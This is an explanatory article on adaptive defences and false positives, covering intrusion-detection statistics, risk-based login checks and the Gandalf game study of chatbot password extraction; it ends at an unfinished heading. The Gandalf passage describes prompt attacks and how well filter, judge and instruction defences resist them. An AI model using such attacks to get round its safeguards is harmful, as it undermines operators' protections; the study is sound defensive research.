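# Adaptive defences that respond to detected user intent, and the misclassification of benign users

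## How adaptive defences work and how their errors are counted

An adaptive defence is a security measure whose strictness depends on how dangerous a user appears to be. For example, a bank lets most card payments through at once but holds a few for checking. A website that normally requires only a password also asks for a code when someone signs in from an unfamiliar country. A chatbot may answer one person's question about computer viruses and refuse a similar question from another. Each of these decisions is based on an estimate, usually automatic, of how likely the person is to mean harm.

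A system's defence posture is the set of restrictions it applies to a user at a given moment. The posture is adaptive if it changes with the estimated threat. Under a fixed posture, strict rules obstruct the great majority of people, who have no harmful purpose (benign users), while loose rules leave the few who mean to misuse the system or do harm with it (adversaries) free to do so. An adaptive posture is meant to avoid this trade-off by restricting only adversaries strictly. It works only as far as the system can distinguish the two groups, which it never does perfectly.

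Most of the theory needed to count an adaptive defence's mistakes is older than AI chatbots. It comes from intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that looks for break-ins in records of computer and user activity, and from the study of decisions in which one kind of mistake is worse than another.

### Signal, unit and response

An adaptive defence has three parts: a signal, a unit and a response. The signal is the evidence the system uses to estimate the threat. It may be the wording of a request, behaviour such as a run of failed logins, the account's history, or what the operator knows of the user's identity. The unit is what the system assesses, which may be a single request, a session, an account over its whole life, or all of the system's traffic, as when an operator tightens the rules for everyone during an attack. In response, the system may require an extra check, pass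 the request to a less capable model (a fallback), refuse it, or suspend the account. It may also relax restrictions, for instance by allowing more to users who have proved their identity or professional purpose, which is called verified access.

The same signal can trigger very different responses, and the harm from a mistake depends heavily on whether the response applies to one request or the whole account. A benign user loses one answer to a wrong refusal, but a wrong suspension takes away everything they used the account for, including work that no detector would have found suspicious.

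The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per request or per user. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one benign request in a thousand, and its errors are independent. A benign user who sends 20 requests then has about a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, and a user who sends 1,000 has about a 63% chance. If an operator suspends accounts after a single flagged request, the one-in-a-thousand figure therefore understates the share of benign users who would be suspended. Real errors are probably not independent. They are likely to cluster on people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, so fewer users are affected, but those users are flagged repeatedly.

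A system cannot observe a user's intent directly, so it infers it from words, times, addresses and account details. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (2000) described the two main ways intrusion detectors do this. Signature detection looks for patterns already listed as undesirable, so it has trouble with attacks that nobody has listed yet. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. Both rely on a proxy for intent. An odd command at three in the morning is equally anomalous whether it comes from a thief with a stolen password or an employee with a deadline. Axelsson also noted that when a detector learns for itself what is normal, a patient attacker can train it to accept his activity as routine.

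Proxies are least reliable for dual-use requests, whose answers can serve both protective and harmful purposes. Someone who asks how a piece of malware evades antivirus tools may be writing it or trying to detect it, and may use the same words in either case. Telling these two users apart requires information beyond the wording, such as the account's history or a verified employer.

### Counting the errors

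A flag is a detector's judgement that a request, session or account looks hostile. A false positive is a flag on something benign, and a false negative is a hostile case that the detector does not flag. Recall is the share of hostile cases that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The base rate is the share of all users or requests that are hostile, regardless of what the detector flags.

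An imaginary service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are hostile. (All figures for this service, here and below, are illustrative.) Its detector has a recall of 90% and flags 1% of benign users, so it flags 90 of the 100 hostile users and 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%. Someone told only that the detector catches 90% of hostile users and flags 1% of benign ones would probably guess that most flagged users are hostile.

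The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that leads from the chance of a flag given hostility to the chance of hostility given a flag:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

where the false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that the detector flags. The rule is easier to use in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a user is hostile by the recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 90 ÷ 1 = 90. So the flag is strong evidence. It takes the chance of hostility from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, and 1 in 112 is still small, because the starting point was so low.

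The formula also shows that when adversaries are rare, precision depends much more on how rarely the detector flags benign users than on its recall. If the imaginary detector had perfect recall, its precision would rise from 0.9% to only 1%. If its recall stayed at 90% and its false-positive rate fell tenfold, to 0.1%, precision would reach about 8%, and a further tenfold cut would bring it to about 47%.

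Other summary figures can hide all this. The detector in the example has an accuracy of 99.0%, meaning that it classifies 99.0% of all cases correctly, but a detector that never flagged anyone would score 99.99%. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Robert Erbacher of the US Army Research Laboratory argued that accuracy should not be used to evaluate intrusion detectors, because the harmless events correctly left alone swamp everything that matters. He also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several incompatible quantities. Some mean the share of benign events that set off an alarm (1% in the example), some the share of alarms that are false (99.1%), some the share of attacks that the detector misses (10%), and some the average of two error rates (5.5%). Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a published false alarm rate unless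 they know its denominator.

A detector's probability scores need similar care because they depend on the mix of cases in its training data. Developers often train and test on data in which attacks are far more common than in real use; Erbacher cites a test set that was 40% attacks. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) derived the correction for a change in base rate. The correction assumes that hostile and benign cases each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. Suppose a detector trained on a half-hostile data set gives a user a 90% probability of hostility. In a population where one user in 10,000 is hostile, the corrected probability is about 0.09%. For the same reason, the precision of a deployed monitor, such as the one OpenAI runs over its coding agent Codex, can be established only on live traffic and not in a laboratory test.

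### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The statistical point is long familiar from medical screening. People who hear how reliable a test is tend to forget how rare the condition is, a mistake that psychologists and statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson brought the point to computer security in a 1999 paper, which he expanded in 2000.

He imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users and a few tens of workstations, producing about 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives 20 suspicious records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. He then asked how low the false-positive rate would have to be for an alarm to be useful. Even with perfect recall, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. With a recall of 70%, which he thought more realistic,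 precision is 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, which sounds excellent, precision drops to around 2%. The security officer then receives about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and will presumably stop checking them.

Axelsson concluded from this that an intrusion detector's performance is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, and that recall matters much less. When he compared published test results with his requirement, every anomaly detector for which he had figures raised false alarms at least ten times too often. Some signature detectors came close to meeting the requirement, but he doubted that their results would carry over to real networks, because the tests had varied the attacks while leaving the harmless background traffic much the same.

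He acknowledged that several of his inputs were guesses. He assumed both the number of intrusions and the use of ten records as the unit, and a different unit gives a different base rate. He also assumed that an operator would tolerate half of all alarms being false, but he had no experiments from computer security to support this. Studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills suggested that operators stop trusting alarms well before that point. His argument still holds despite these guesses, because refuting it would require showing that attacks are common, and in most systems they are not.

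Later work suggests that the profession was slow to learn this lesson. Two decades later, Erbacher found that false alarm rates had improved by a factor of ten at best, while the volume of data had grown by much more. He calculated that with an inbound flow of 2.5 terabytes a day, a figure from 2011, a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets would raise some 440,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, an organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Packets are the worst possible unit for this calculation, and he conceded that sessions are less problematic, so the figure is better read as an extreme illustration than as a forecast. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* shows the same effect on a practical scale.

 

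That 2022 paper aimed to detect malicious use of the legitimate tools already on a computer. When its models were tested for false positives, they produced far more than expected, and the excess was only later traced to the base rate. The paper recommends accepting the extra alarms and having human analysts review them, because further tuning would cause the models to miss real attacks.

That advice assumes that an analyst reviews a flag before it has any consequence, as in intrusion detection, where a false positive mostly wastes an expert's time. An adaptive defence often responds automatically, so a false positive affects a benign user, who may never learn why the service became slower, stricter or unavailable.

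### When a flag justifies tightening

A flag can be useful even when its precision is low. Airport scanners stop many people because of belt buckles, but few travellers think the scanners should be removed. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) responded similarly to proposals, including Axelsson's, to judge a detector by a required level of false alarms. They argued that the right measure is expected cost, which combines the detector's two error rates, the base rate and the cost of each kind of error.

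The rule for a single user follows in a few steps. Let p be the probability that the user is hostile, given everything the system knows, flag included. Let c be the cost of wrongly restricting a benign user, L the harm that an adversary does if nothing stops them, and r the share of that harm which the restriction prevents. Restricting the user has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, since the cost arises only if the user is benign. It has an expected benefit of p × rL. Restriction pays when the benefit is larger, and rearranging gives the threshold:

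tighten when p > c ÷ (c + rL)

With c = 1, r = 1 and L = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. A flagged user of the imaginary service, at 0.9%, is well above it, so the operator should restrict flagged users even though each is almost certainly innocent. With L = 50, the threshold rises to about 2%, and the flag no longer justifies the restriction because 0.9% is below it.

Elkan gave the general version of this rule and pointed out that it can be rational to act as if a person belonged to the less likely group. In his example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. He put the cost of annoying a customer with a wrong refusal and the benefit of a correct one at $20 each, the loss from an approved fraud at the full amount, and the profit on an honest sale at 2%. With those figures, the bank does better to refuse a $50 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds about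 23%, and a $1,000 purchase when it exceeds about 4%.

The threshold depends on the response as much as on the stakes. Dividing through by c shows that the response affects the threshold only through the ratio r/c, the harm a restriction prevents per unit of trouble to benign users. Suppose that suspension causes a benign user 1 unit of trouble and stops all the harm, while an extra identity check causes 0.05 units and stops half. With L = 50, the threshold is 2% for suspension and 0.2% for the check. Milder responses therefore justify lower thresholds, and a sensible system has several responses, with the mildest used at the lowest probabilities. But a mild response must still prevent enough harm to justify a lower threshold. If the check stopped only 2% of the harm, its threshold would be higher than that for suspension.

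Neither c nor L is easy to know. Ulvila and Gaffney pointed out that the cost of a false alarm includes the degraded service that users experience during an investigation, and that it varies with the response, from extra logging to disconnection. r is at least as hard to know, because an adversary who can open a new account in a minute, or get the same help elsewhere, loses little from a suspension.

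### Three policies on the same population

The same quantities can be used to compare whole policies. This comparison uses the earlier service, with 999,900 benign users and 100 adversaries, and sets c = 1 and r = 1. A policy that is never strict allows the full harm from every adversary. A policy that is always strict prevents all of that harm but imposes the cost c on every benign user. The adaptive policy restricts only flagged users, so its loss is 9,999 for the false positives plus L for each adversary that the detector misses. The losses below are illustrative.

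| Policy | L = 1,000, recall 90% | L = 50, recall 90% | L = 1,000, recall 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never strict | 100,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Always strict | 999,900 | 999,900 | 999,900 |
| Adaptive | 19,999 | 10,499 | 99,999 |

At L = 1,000, the adaptive policy removes four-fifths of the loss. At L = 50, its loss is about twice that of never being strict, because the 90 adversaries it stops would have done 4,500 worth of harm and the 9,999 benign users it restricts lose more than that in total. The policies break even when L is about 111, the number of benign users restricted for each adversary stopped. A gentler response, the identity check described above, reduces the total loss at L = 50 to about 3,250, compared with 5,000 for never being strict.

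The ranking also depends on the base rate. For this detector at L = 1,000, the adaptive policy is the best of the three as long as hostile users make up between roughly 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 100 of the population. Below that range, flags are so rarely right that the operator does better to ignore them. Above it, even unflagged users are risky enough to restrict. Ulvila and Gaffney found the same pattern using error rates similar to those of a detector from a 1998 test sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Assuming that a missed intrusion does 500 times as much harm as a false alarm, they found that responding to alarms was the best policy for base rates between about 7 in 100 million and 7 in 1,000. The test had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions, which is well inside that range.

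They also showed that, with two detectors that err independently, the operator should respond only when both raise an alarm if attacks are very rare, but when either does if attacks are more common. At the base rate of the DARPA test, two detectors of equal quality cut the expected cost to less than a third of that with one. Much of this reduction depends on independence, because two detectors that both react to the vocabulary of hacking will misjudge the same security researcher.

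Waiting can provide the second source of evidence, though it also gives a possible hacker more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research study with the user as its unit of analysis, examined how long a system should wait after a signal before it acts. In the study's simulations, a simple waiting rule outperformed both a policy based on Bayes' rule and "m-strike" policies, which act after a set number of signals. The Gandalf experiment used a similar approach to m-strike when it locked sessions after repeated suspicious prompts. The result comes only from simulation, and waiting suits slow intrusions better than cases where a single answer could enable harm.

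### Adversaries who change their behaviour

In the last column of the table, adversaries have learned to avoid the detector, and recall has fallen from 90% to 10%. The adaptive policy now stops only ten adversaries, and its loss of 99,999 is one unit lower than the loss with no defence. Benign users have no bad intent to hide and usually do not know that they need to avoid the detector, so the policy still restricts 9,999 of them.

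Earlier evaluations of intrusion detectors treated the base rate, the false-positive rate and recall as fixed. In *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) observed that an intruder can partly control all three by attacking more or less often, sending harmless traffic crafted to set off alarms, and disguising attacks as normal activity. They proposed choosing the detector that does best against the worst intruder within stated limits, rather than the one that does best on average.

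Their experiment used a simple detector of buffer overflows, attacks that feed a program more data than it has room for. The detector raised an alarm whenever a program ran with an input longer than a set limit. The researchers tuned the limit on two weeks of data containing 81,108 program runs and 13 attacks, which gave an expected cost of 0.028 per run. On three other weeks the same limit gave a cost of 0.069, although attacks were rarer in those weeks, which should have lowered the cost. A larger share of the attacks got past the detector, and everyday programs such as the search tool grep ran with unusually long inputs for legitimate reasons. When the researchers instead chose the limit assuming that a tenth of attacks would evade detection and that some new normal behaviour would raise alarms, the cost in those three weeks was 0.027.

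The exact figures deserve little trust because the data set contained so few attacks and other researchers had already criticised it. The direction of the error is more informative. Tuning on past data made the detector look better than it was on both kinds of mistake. Cárdenas and colleagues also acknowledged the opposite danger, that an operator who plans for an intruder who never comes may choose a worse setting than necessary.

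Unpredictability can limit what an adversary gains by adapting. In another example from the same work, a monitor checks whether the nodes of a wireless network forward each other's messages. It detects 75% of failures to forward, but also wrongly reports 50% of honest behaviour as failures. An operator who always believes the monitor can be wrong up to 50% of the time, depending on how often a selfish node cheats. An operator who believes its reports at random 80% of the time, and otherwise ignores them, is wrong 40% of the time however the node behaves. This lowers the worst-case error rate only from 50% to 40%, and the operator ignores a fifth of the correct alarms.

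## Login checks that become stricter when a sign-in looks risky

Websites used adaptive defences on their login pages well before today's AI chatbots existed, and researchers have measured the results on real users. In risk-based authentication, a website compares each sign-in with the account's earlier ones and asks for extra proof of identity only when the new one looks unusual. The website estimates whether the person signing in owns the account and does not consider their intentions, so a fraudster who signs in to his own account on his own laptop looks as safe as any other owner. A hostile sign-in here is one by someone other than the owner, and a false positive is an extra check or a block imposed on the owner.

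Websites need to check more than the password because thieves steal passwords in bulk and people reuse them. Two-factor authentication, which routinely asks for a second proof such as a code from a phone, would stop most thieves, but few people switch it on. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) cited adoption rates of 2.5% on Twitter and about 4% on Facebook. Risk-based authentication gives users without two-factor authentication some of the same protection, with fewer interruptions.

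### Turning a sign-in into a score

A site assesses a sign-in using the information a browser reveals when it connects. The IP address, the numerical address of the internet connection, indicates the internet provider and an approximate location. The user agent, a line of text sent with every request, identifies the browser, the operating system and usually the type of device. The site also has the time of the sign-in and the account's login history. *AdaptAuth* (2025) proposes adding finer details such as installed fonts, screen resolution and the number of failed attempts in the session.

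Most sites keep their scoring methods secret. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published what they described as the first public evaluation of such a system, using data from the professional network LinkedIn, where two of them worked. Their score is a likelihood ratio, which compares how common a sign-in's features are among attacks with how common they are among the owner's own sign-ins. For a sign-in to account u from network n with browser b:

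score = [p(n | attack) ÷ p(n | owner)] × [p(b | attack) ÷ p(b | owner)] × [p(u | attack) ÷ p(u | legitimate)]

p(n | attack) is the share of attacks that come from network n, and p(n | owner) is the share of the owner's sign-ins that come from it. The browser terms are defined the same way. The last bracket compares the account's share of all attacks with its share of all legitimate sign-ins. Multiplying the brackets assumes that network and browser are independent. Freeman and colleagues knew this was only roughly true, since mobile browsers tend to appear on phone companies' networks.

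The service sets two thresholds. It admits the user if the risk score is below the lower one and blocks the sign-in if the score is above the upper one. In between, it issues a challenge, such as asking for a code it has just sent to the account owner's phone.

Ingrid, an invented user in Norway, nearly always signs in from home on one laptop. One day she signs in from a hotel abroad. The hotel's network accounts for 1% of attacks and an estimated 0.1% of Ingrid's sign-ins, a ratio of 10. Her usual browser appears in 20% of attacks and 80% of her sign-ins, a ratio of 0.25. If the last bracketed term is 1, her score is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. This falls between the thresholds of 1 and 1,000, so the service challenges her. The table compares this sign-in with three others, assuming that one in 1,000 sign-ins with the right password is an attack. All the figures are illustrative.

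| Sign-in | Network ratio | Browser ratio | Score | Chance of an attack | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid at home | 1.8% ÷ 90% = 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.0005% | Admit |
| Ingrid at the hotel | 1% ÷ 0.1% = 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25% | Challenge |
| Thief running a script on a rented server | 10% ÷ 0.05% = 200 | 5% ÷ 0.05% = 100 | 20,000 | 95% | Block |
| Thief imitating Ingrid | 3% ÷ 2% = 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.04% | Admit |

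At the hotel, the chance that Ingrid is a thief is only about 1 in 400, but a challenge is mild enough to justify a low threshold for issuing one. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) applies the same expected-cost reasoning to banks, which can accept, challenge or reject a sign-in. In that model, a challenge also yields new evidence, unlike a plain restriction.

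Ingrid had never signed in from the hotel network, so a simple count would give it a probability of zero rather than 0.1%, and the score would require dividing by zero. Freeman and colleagues avoided this with smoothing, a technique from language modelling that reserves some probability for things not yet seen. If a user has logged in nine times from nine addresses and the method allows for three unseen ones, each of the twelve gets a probability of 1/12. They refined this so that a new address at a familiar provider counts as more likely than one in a new country.

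The size of the allowance for unseen addresses mattered a great deal. In the researchers' small worked example, a login from a new country came out half as probable as one from a familiar address, which they considered far too lenient. A larger allowance makes each unseen address less probable, and it raised the recall of one version of their model from 43% to 88% at the same false-positive rate.

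The attack side of the ratio is harder to estimate because confirmed takeovers are rare. Freeman and colleagues instead estimated it from how common an address or browser is overall and a reputation score based on its record of abuse.

### Thieves who imitate the owner

Freeman and colleagues tested the score by building login histories from six months of LinkedIn data and using them to score logins from the next six months. The test data held about 300,000 legitimate logins, accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as hijacked, and one attack by a botnet, a network of compromised computers. Flagging every login from a country new to the account would have caught 99% of the botnet's attempts but less than 7% of the hijackings, and would have wrongly flagged 3.7% of legitimate logins. When set to wrongly flag 10% of legitimate logins, the best version of the score caught 95% of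 the botnet's attempts and 77% of the hijackings.

The hijackings in the test were hard cases because they had all got past LinkedIn's existing defences. The test also replayed old data, so nobody faced a real challenge. Freeman and colleagues called the 10% rate arbitrary and left each business to choose its own. If one sign-in in 1,000 were hostile, fewer than 1% of the flags at the 10% rate would be correct.

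The researchers then simulated thieves who knew more about the victim. The score caught nearly all of those who had only a password, 99% of those who also connected from the victim's country, and 74% of those who copied the victim's user agent as well. A fake login page can collect these details along with the password.

Imitation works because each copied feature is common among the owner's own sign-ins, which lowers that feature's ratio. In the table, the thief imitating Ingrid scores 0.38, while Ingrid's sign-in from her holiday hotel scores 2.5. No threshold can catch this thief without also flagging Ingrid at the hotel.

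Some evidence is hard for a thief to copy, such as an IP address's record of abuse. When Freeman and colleagues removed the reputation scores for addresses, the share of the best imitators' attempts that were detected fell from 74% to 19%. Wiefling and colleagues instead counted how often each address or browser appeared in failed logins, and adding these counts made owners and thieves harder to tell apart. Thieves had probably chosen popular browsers, so honest people with the same browsers received high risk scores. The two results are compatible because a raw count of failed logins partly measures popularity, whereas a reputation score is meant to measure how likely an address is to be abusive.

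Distance is also hard to fake. A thief can route a connection through the victim's country, but the signal still has to travel to the thief's real location and back. Wiefling and colleagues replaced the full IP address with this round-trip time, while keeping the provider and country, and found that it distinguished simulated thieves from owners almost as well. To defeat this check, a thief needs a device in the right area, which some criminals have because they control other people's computers through malware.

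### How often owners would face a check

Wiefling and colleagues used a larger data set than Freeman's, from a login service of the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor. It covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts over a year, including 87 successful takeovers that the company's security team had identified. The researchers simulated several kinds of attacker, set the threshold to catch a chosen share of each kind, and replayed every legitimate login to see how often the owner would have faced a check.

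Catching the last few percent of attackers required checking legitimate owners much more often. For a typical owner with 12 past logins, catching 90% of attackers who knew the victim's location, device and browser required a check about once every 12 logins. Catching 99% required one every four logins, and catching 99.5% required one every 2.4. Among the 87 real takeovers, a check every six logins would have caught 78%, but catching 90% would have required one at every login.

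Wiefling and colleagues concluded that owners would rarely face a check. That is fair compared with requiring a second proof at every login, but one check in four logins is well above the 10% that Freeman and colleagues allowed. Few of Telenor's customers also had as many as 12 past logins. The average was 3.8 over the year, and with a history of four, catching 99% of these attackers would have meant checking the owner at every second login. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), an earlier study of a site with only 780 users, reported more favourable results, with owners mostly facing no checks as long as the target for catching attackers was below 98%.

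People who log in less often also face more checks. With the threshold set to catch 99% of the same attackers, daily users faced a check on every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less often faced one almost every time. Wiefling and colleagues attribute this to the longer gaps between logins, during which people update browsers, replace devices and get new IP addresses. The way the score is calculated adds to the effect. If thieves are equally likely to target every account, the last bracket in the formula is ten times as large for an account with a tenth of the usual number of logins.

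Unusual but innocent circumstances have a similar effect. Wiefling and colleagues gave the example of rural Myanmar, where people rely on mobile phone shop staff to set up their online accounts. Many accounts are therefore created from one connection, which a system tuned on Norwegian customers would flag as likely fraud. They recommended adjusting the settings to local habits and accepting lower recall on sites that people visit rarely. At Telenor, lowering the recall target from 99.5% to 97% would have given people who logged in less than monthly roughly the same experience as daily users.

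People seem to accept occasional checks. *Verify It's You*, a 65-participant study by Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, found that users considered risk-based authentication more usable than equivalent two-factor methods and more secure than a password alone.

### What happened when Google challenged people

Flagging a risky sign-in works only if thieves fail the challenge that follows and owners pass it. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) measured how often each happened at Google in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*. They identified hijacking attempts using separate intelligence on stolen passwords and known victims, along with Google's bot detection. This gave them 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers (who trick people into handing over their passwords) and 453 to attackers who targeted particular people. For owners, they used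 several samples of 300,000 challenges each.

Bots failed every challenge that required a phone or a code from a backup email account. The table shows that people were more successful. Its last column covers sign-ins that came from unfamiliar devices and networks but that Google considered low-risk, so nearly all of those users were probably the accounts' real owners.

| Challenge | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped | Presumed owners who passed |
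|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a prompt on a phone | 99% | 90% | 38% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 96% | 76% | 62% |
| Enter a code from a backup email account | 92% | Too few cases | 5% |
| Name the recovery email address | 68% | 79% (±26 points) | 66% |
| Name the registered phone number | 26% | 50% (±20 points) | 65% |
| Name the last login location | 10% | Too few cases | 77% |

Owners found the question about their last login location easiest to answer, but it stopped almost no phishers, who can get the answer from the victim just as they get the password. Text messages were a better compromise. Nearly as many owners passed that check as passed the phone-number question, and far fewer phishers did. Google's system therefore chooses the strongest challenge that the owner should be able to pass, and doesn't let anyone who fails it switch to a weaker kind.

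The type of challenge can matter more than the score. Suppose a site flagged 74% of imitators, as in the LinkedIn simulation, and its challenges worked as well as Google's did against phishers. Text-message codes would then stop about 71% of all imitators, while the location question would stop about 7%, with the same number of false positives.

Overall, Google's system blocked more than 99.99% of bot attempts and 92% of attacks that began with phishing, but it also delayed many account owners. Only 47.8% of challenged sign-ins succeeded in the same session, compared with 89.5% when a familiar user needed only a password. Within a week, however, 97.3% of challenged users had got into their accounts, slightly more than the 95.8% for passwords alone.

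Some of those who failed in that first session may have been hijackers, because Doerfler and colleagues could not remove all hijackers from the sample. Most of the rest probably lacked what the challenge asked for. In a separate experiment on familiar devices, users often skipped or abandoned the challenge, but they had little reason to try because Google let them in regardless. Google's post *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019) reported that 38% of users had no access to their phone when challenged and that 34% could not recall their secondary email address. Google cited this risk of lockout as a reason not to challenge every sign-in.

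The weekly figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because some owners got in by going back to a familiar device or network, where Google had no reason to challenge them. That does not help a traveller who needs an account that evening. A site therefore still needs a procedure for owners who cannot pass the challenge. According to Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4*, a guide to the current US government standard for digital identity covers formal processes for user redress.

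### Proving identity and proving intent

Login services can tolerate many false positives because an owner who is wrongly flagged can usually prove their identity without anyone's help. This often takes seconds, though the Google figures show that it can take days. The challenge also requires something that owners tend to have and thieves tend to lack, such as the owner's phone. This evidence is largely separate from the network and browser signals used in the risk score, so a thief who has copied both must still pass the challenge.

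Passing the challenge also makes the next false positive less likely. The service adds the successful sign-in to the account's history, so the hotel network is no longer new. If the network's estimated share of Ingrid's sign-ins rises from 0.1% to 2%, her score the next evening is 0.125 and the service admits her without a check. The operator also learns that the flag was wrong. An attacker may try to lock an account's owner out by making the account look suspicious.

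NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standard behind the implementation guide, define authentication as establishing that a person controls the secrets needed to log in, which a computer can check. No comparable test exists for intent. If a chatbot asks the sender of a dual-use request to explain its purpose, a defender and a criminal can give the same answer, and neither can prove it with a phone or a code. An identity check can show that someone works for a security company, and some AI companies loosen their limits on that basis, but it only makes a harmless purpose more likely. The account owner's purpose can also change after the check.

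A benign user whom a chatbot wrongly refuses has no quick way to overturn the decision, and the operator may never learn of the mistake. The false-positive rates that login services accept are a poor guide to what is tolerable for chatbots. Flagging one legitimate sign-in in ten is tolerable when most account owners can clear the flag themselves, but the same rate would be much harder to defend if each flag meant a refusal or a suspended account.

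## The Gandalf experiment: locking a session after repeated suspicious prompts

A chatbot can wait for more evidence of a user's intent before it imposes a severe restriction. Attackers usually need several attempts to get past a chatbot's defences, and many of the failed attempts are flagged. A system that counts flags over a conversation can refuse the first few suspicious prompts one at a time, then lock the session so that the user can send nothing more. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used attacks recorded in an online game to estimate what such a lockout would achieve. They presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. All of them worked for Lakera, which sells defences for AI applications, so they had a commercial interest in the result. They also published their data and code, which lets others check it.

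Prompt attacks are messages written to make a language model depart from the task its developer set. They are possible because the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's message as one stream of text and cannot reliably identify which parts to follow.

### Measuring attackers and benign users separately

Pfister and colleagues based their analysis on the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model (D-SEC). In it, a developer chooses the defences, and attackers and benign users then interact with the application in sessions, each a series of prompts and replies. An attacker can use each reply to write a better prompt, and the defence can take earlier prompts into account. Tests that score single prompts from a fixed list don't measure either effect.

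D-SEC uses one measure for each group:

attacker failure rate (AFR) = share of attacker sessions in which no attack succeeds

session completion rate (SCR) = share of benign sessions that the defence does not block

The developer then combines security, Q, and usability, R, into a single score called developer utility:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

Here Q is the AFR, R is the SCR, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The best defence blocks everything when λ is 0 and nothing when λ is 1.

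Neither rate depends on how common attackers are, because each covers only one group. The weight λ must therefore reflect the base rate as well as the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let b be the base rate, c the cost of blocking a benign session and L the harm done by an attacker who succeeds. The defence with the highest V is then also the one with the lowest expected cost if

λ = (1 − b)c ÷ [(1 − b)c + bL]

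In the imaginary service from the first section, one user in 10,000 is hostile. With c = 1 and L = 1,000, λ should be about 0.91. A developer who chooses 0.5 because it sounds balanced implicitly assumes that a successful attacker does about 10,000 times as much harm as a blocked benign session.

### The password game

In the game Gandalf, players try to extract a secret password from a chatbot. A player who enters the right password moves on to a level with stronger defences. This gives researchers a reliable record of which attacks worked, whereas in many other tests they have to guess from the text of the reply. The game has been online since May 2023, and more than a million people have played it.

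Pfister and colleagues ran a randomised version of the Gandalf game in October and November 2024. They recorded 279,675 prompts from 15,402 players in 36,239 sessions, where a session is one player's attempt at one level. The game randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a text summariser or a chatbot allowed to talk only about wizards. Players solved fewer levels when the application was narrower. With GPT-4, they solved an average of 1.73 levels against the general chatbot and 1.28 against the summariser.

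The first level had no defence, and the second added a one-line instruction to keep the password secret. The next three levels came in random order. One blocked any message containing words such as "password" or "secret", and any reply containing the password. Another used a second copy of the model to check whether the reply gave the password away. The other used long, detailed instructions with examples of tricks to refuse. The final level combined all three defences.

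Gandalf has no benign users, since everyone who plays it is trying to extract the password. Pfister and colleagues therefore measured usability with 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and 60 borderline prompts they wrote. The borderline prompts are innocent but resemble attacks, such as a question about the difference between passkeys and passwords or a request to spell a treasure-hunt clue backwards. The table gives the results for GPT-4 as a general chatbot.

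| Defence | Attacker sessions that failed | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | Borderline prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction | 20% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Forbidden words | 43% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Second model as judge | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Detailed instructions | 93% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| All combined | Not comparable | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The combined level can't be compared with the others because only players who had beaten every other level reached it. In the general chatbot version, 24.4% of players beat all three middle levels and 0.7% beat the last level. The failure rates also include players who gave up, which is presumably why 11% of GPT-4 sessions failed even with no defence. Pfister and colleagues warned against using the figures to rank types of defence, because they had put more work into the detailed instructions than into the judge.

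The last two columns matter more for benign users. The same combined defence wrongly flags about one ordinary prompt in 50 and about one borderline prompt in four. A company could truthfully advertise the one-in-50 figure to a customer, such as an IT support desk, whose users mostly send borderline prompts.

Combining defences involves the same trade-off that Ulvila and Gaffney found for intrusion detectors. Pfister and colleagues resubmitted the last prompts from many sessions to all three middle defences. Blocking a prompt if any defence flagged it stopped 87% of the attacks but let through only 62% of the borderline prompts. Blocking only if all three flagged it let through 99% of the borderline prompts but stopped just 15% of the attacks. At λ = 0.5, the best rule was between these two in strictness and scored 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the strict rule and 0.57 for the lenient one.

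### Answers that get worse without a refusal

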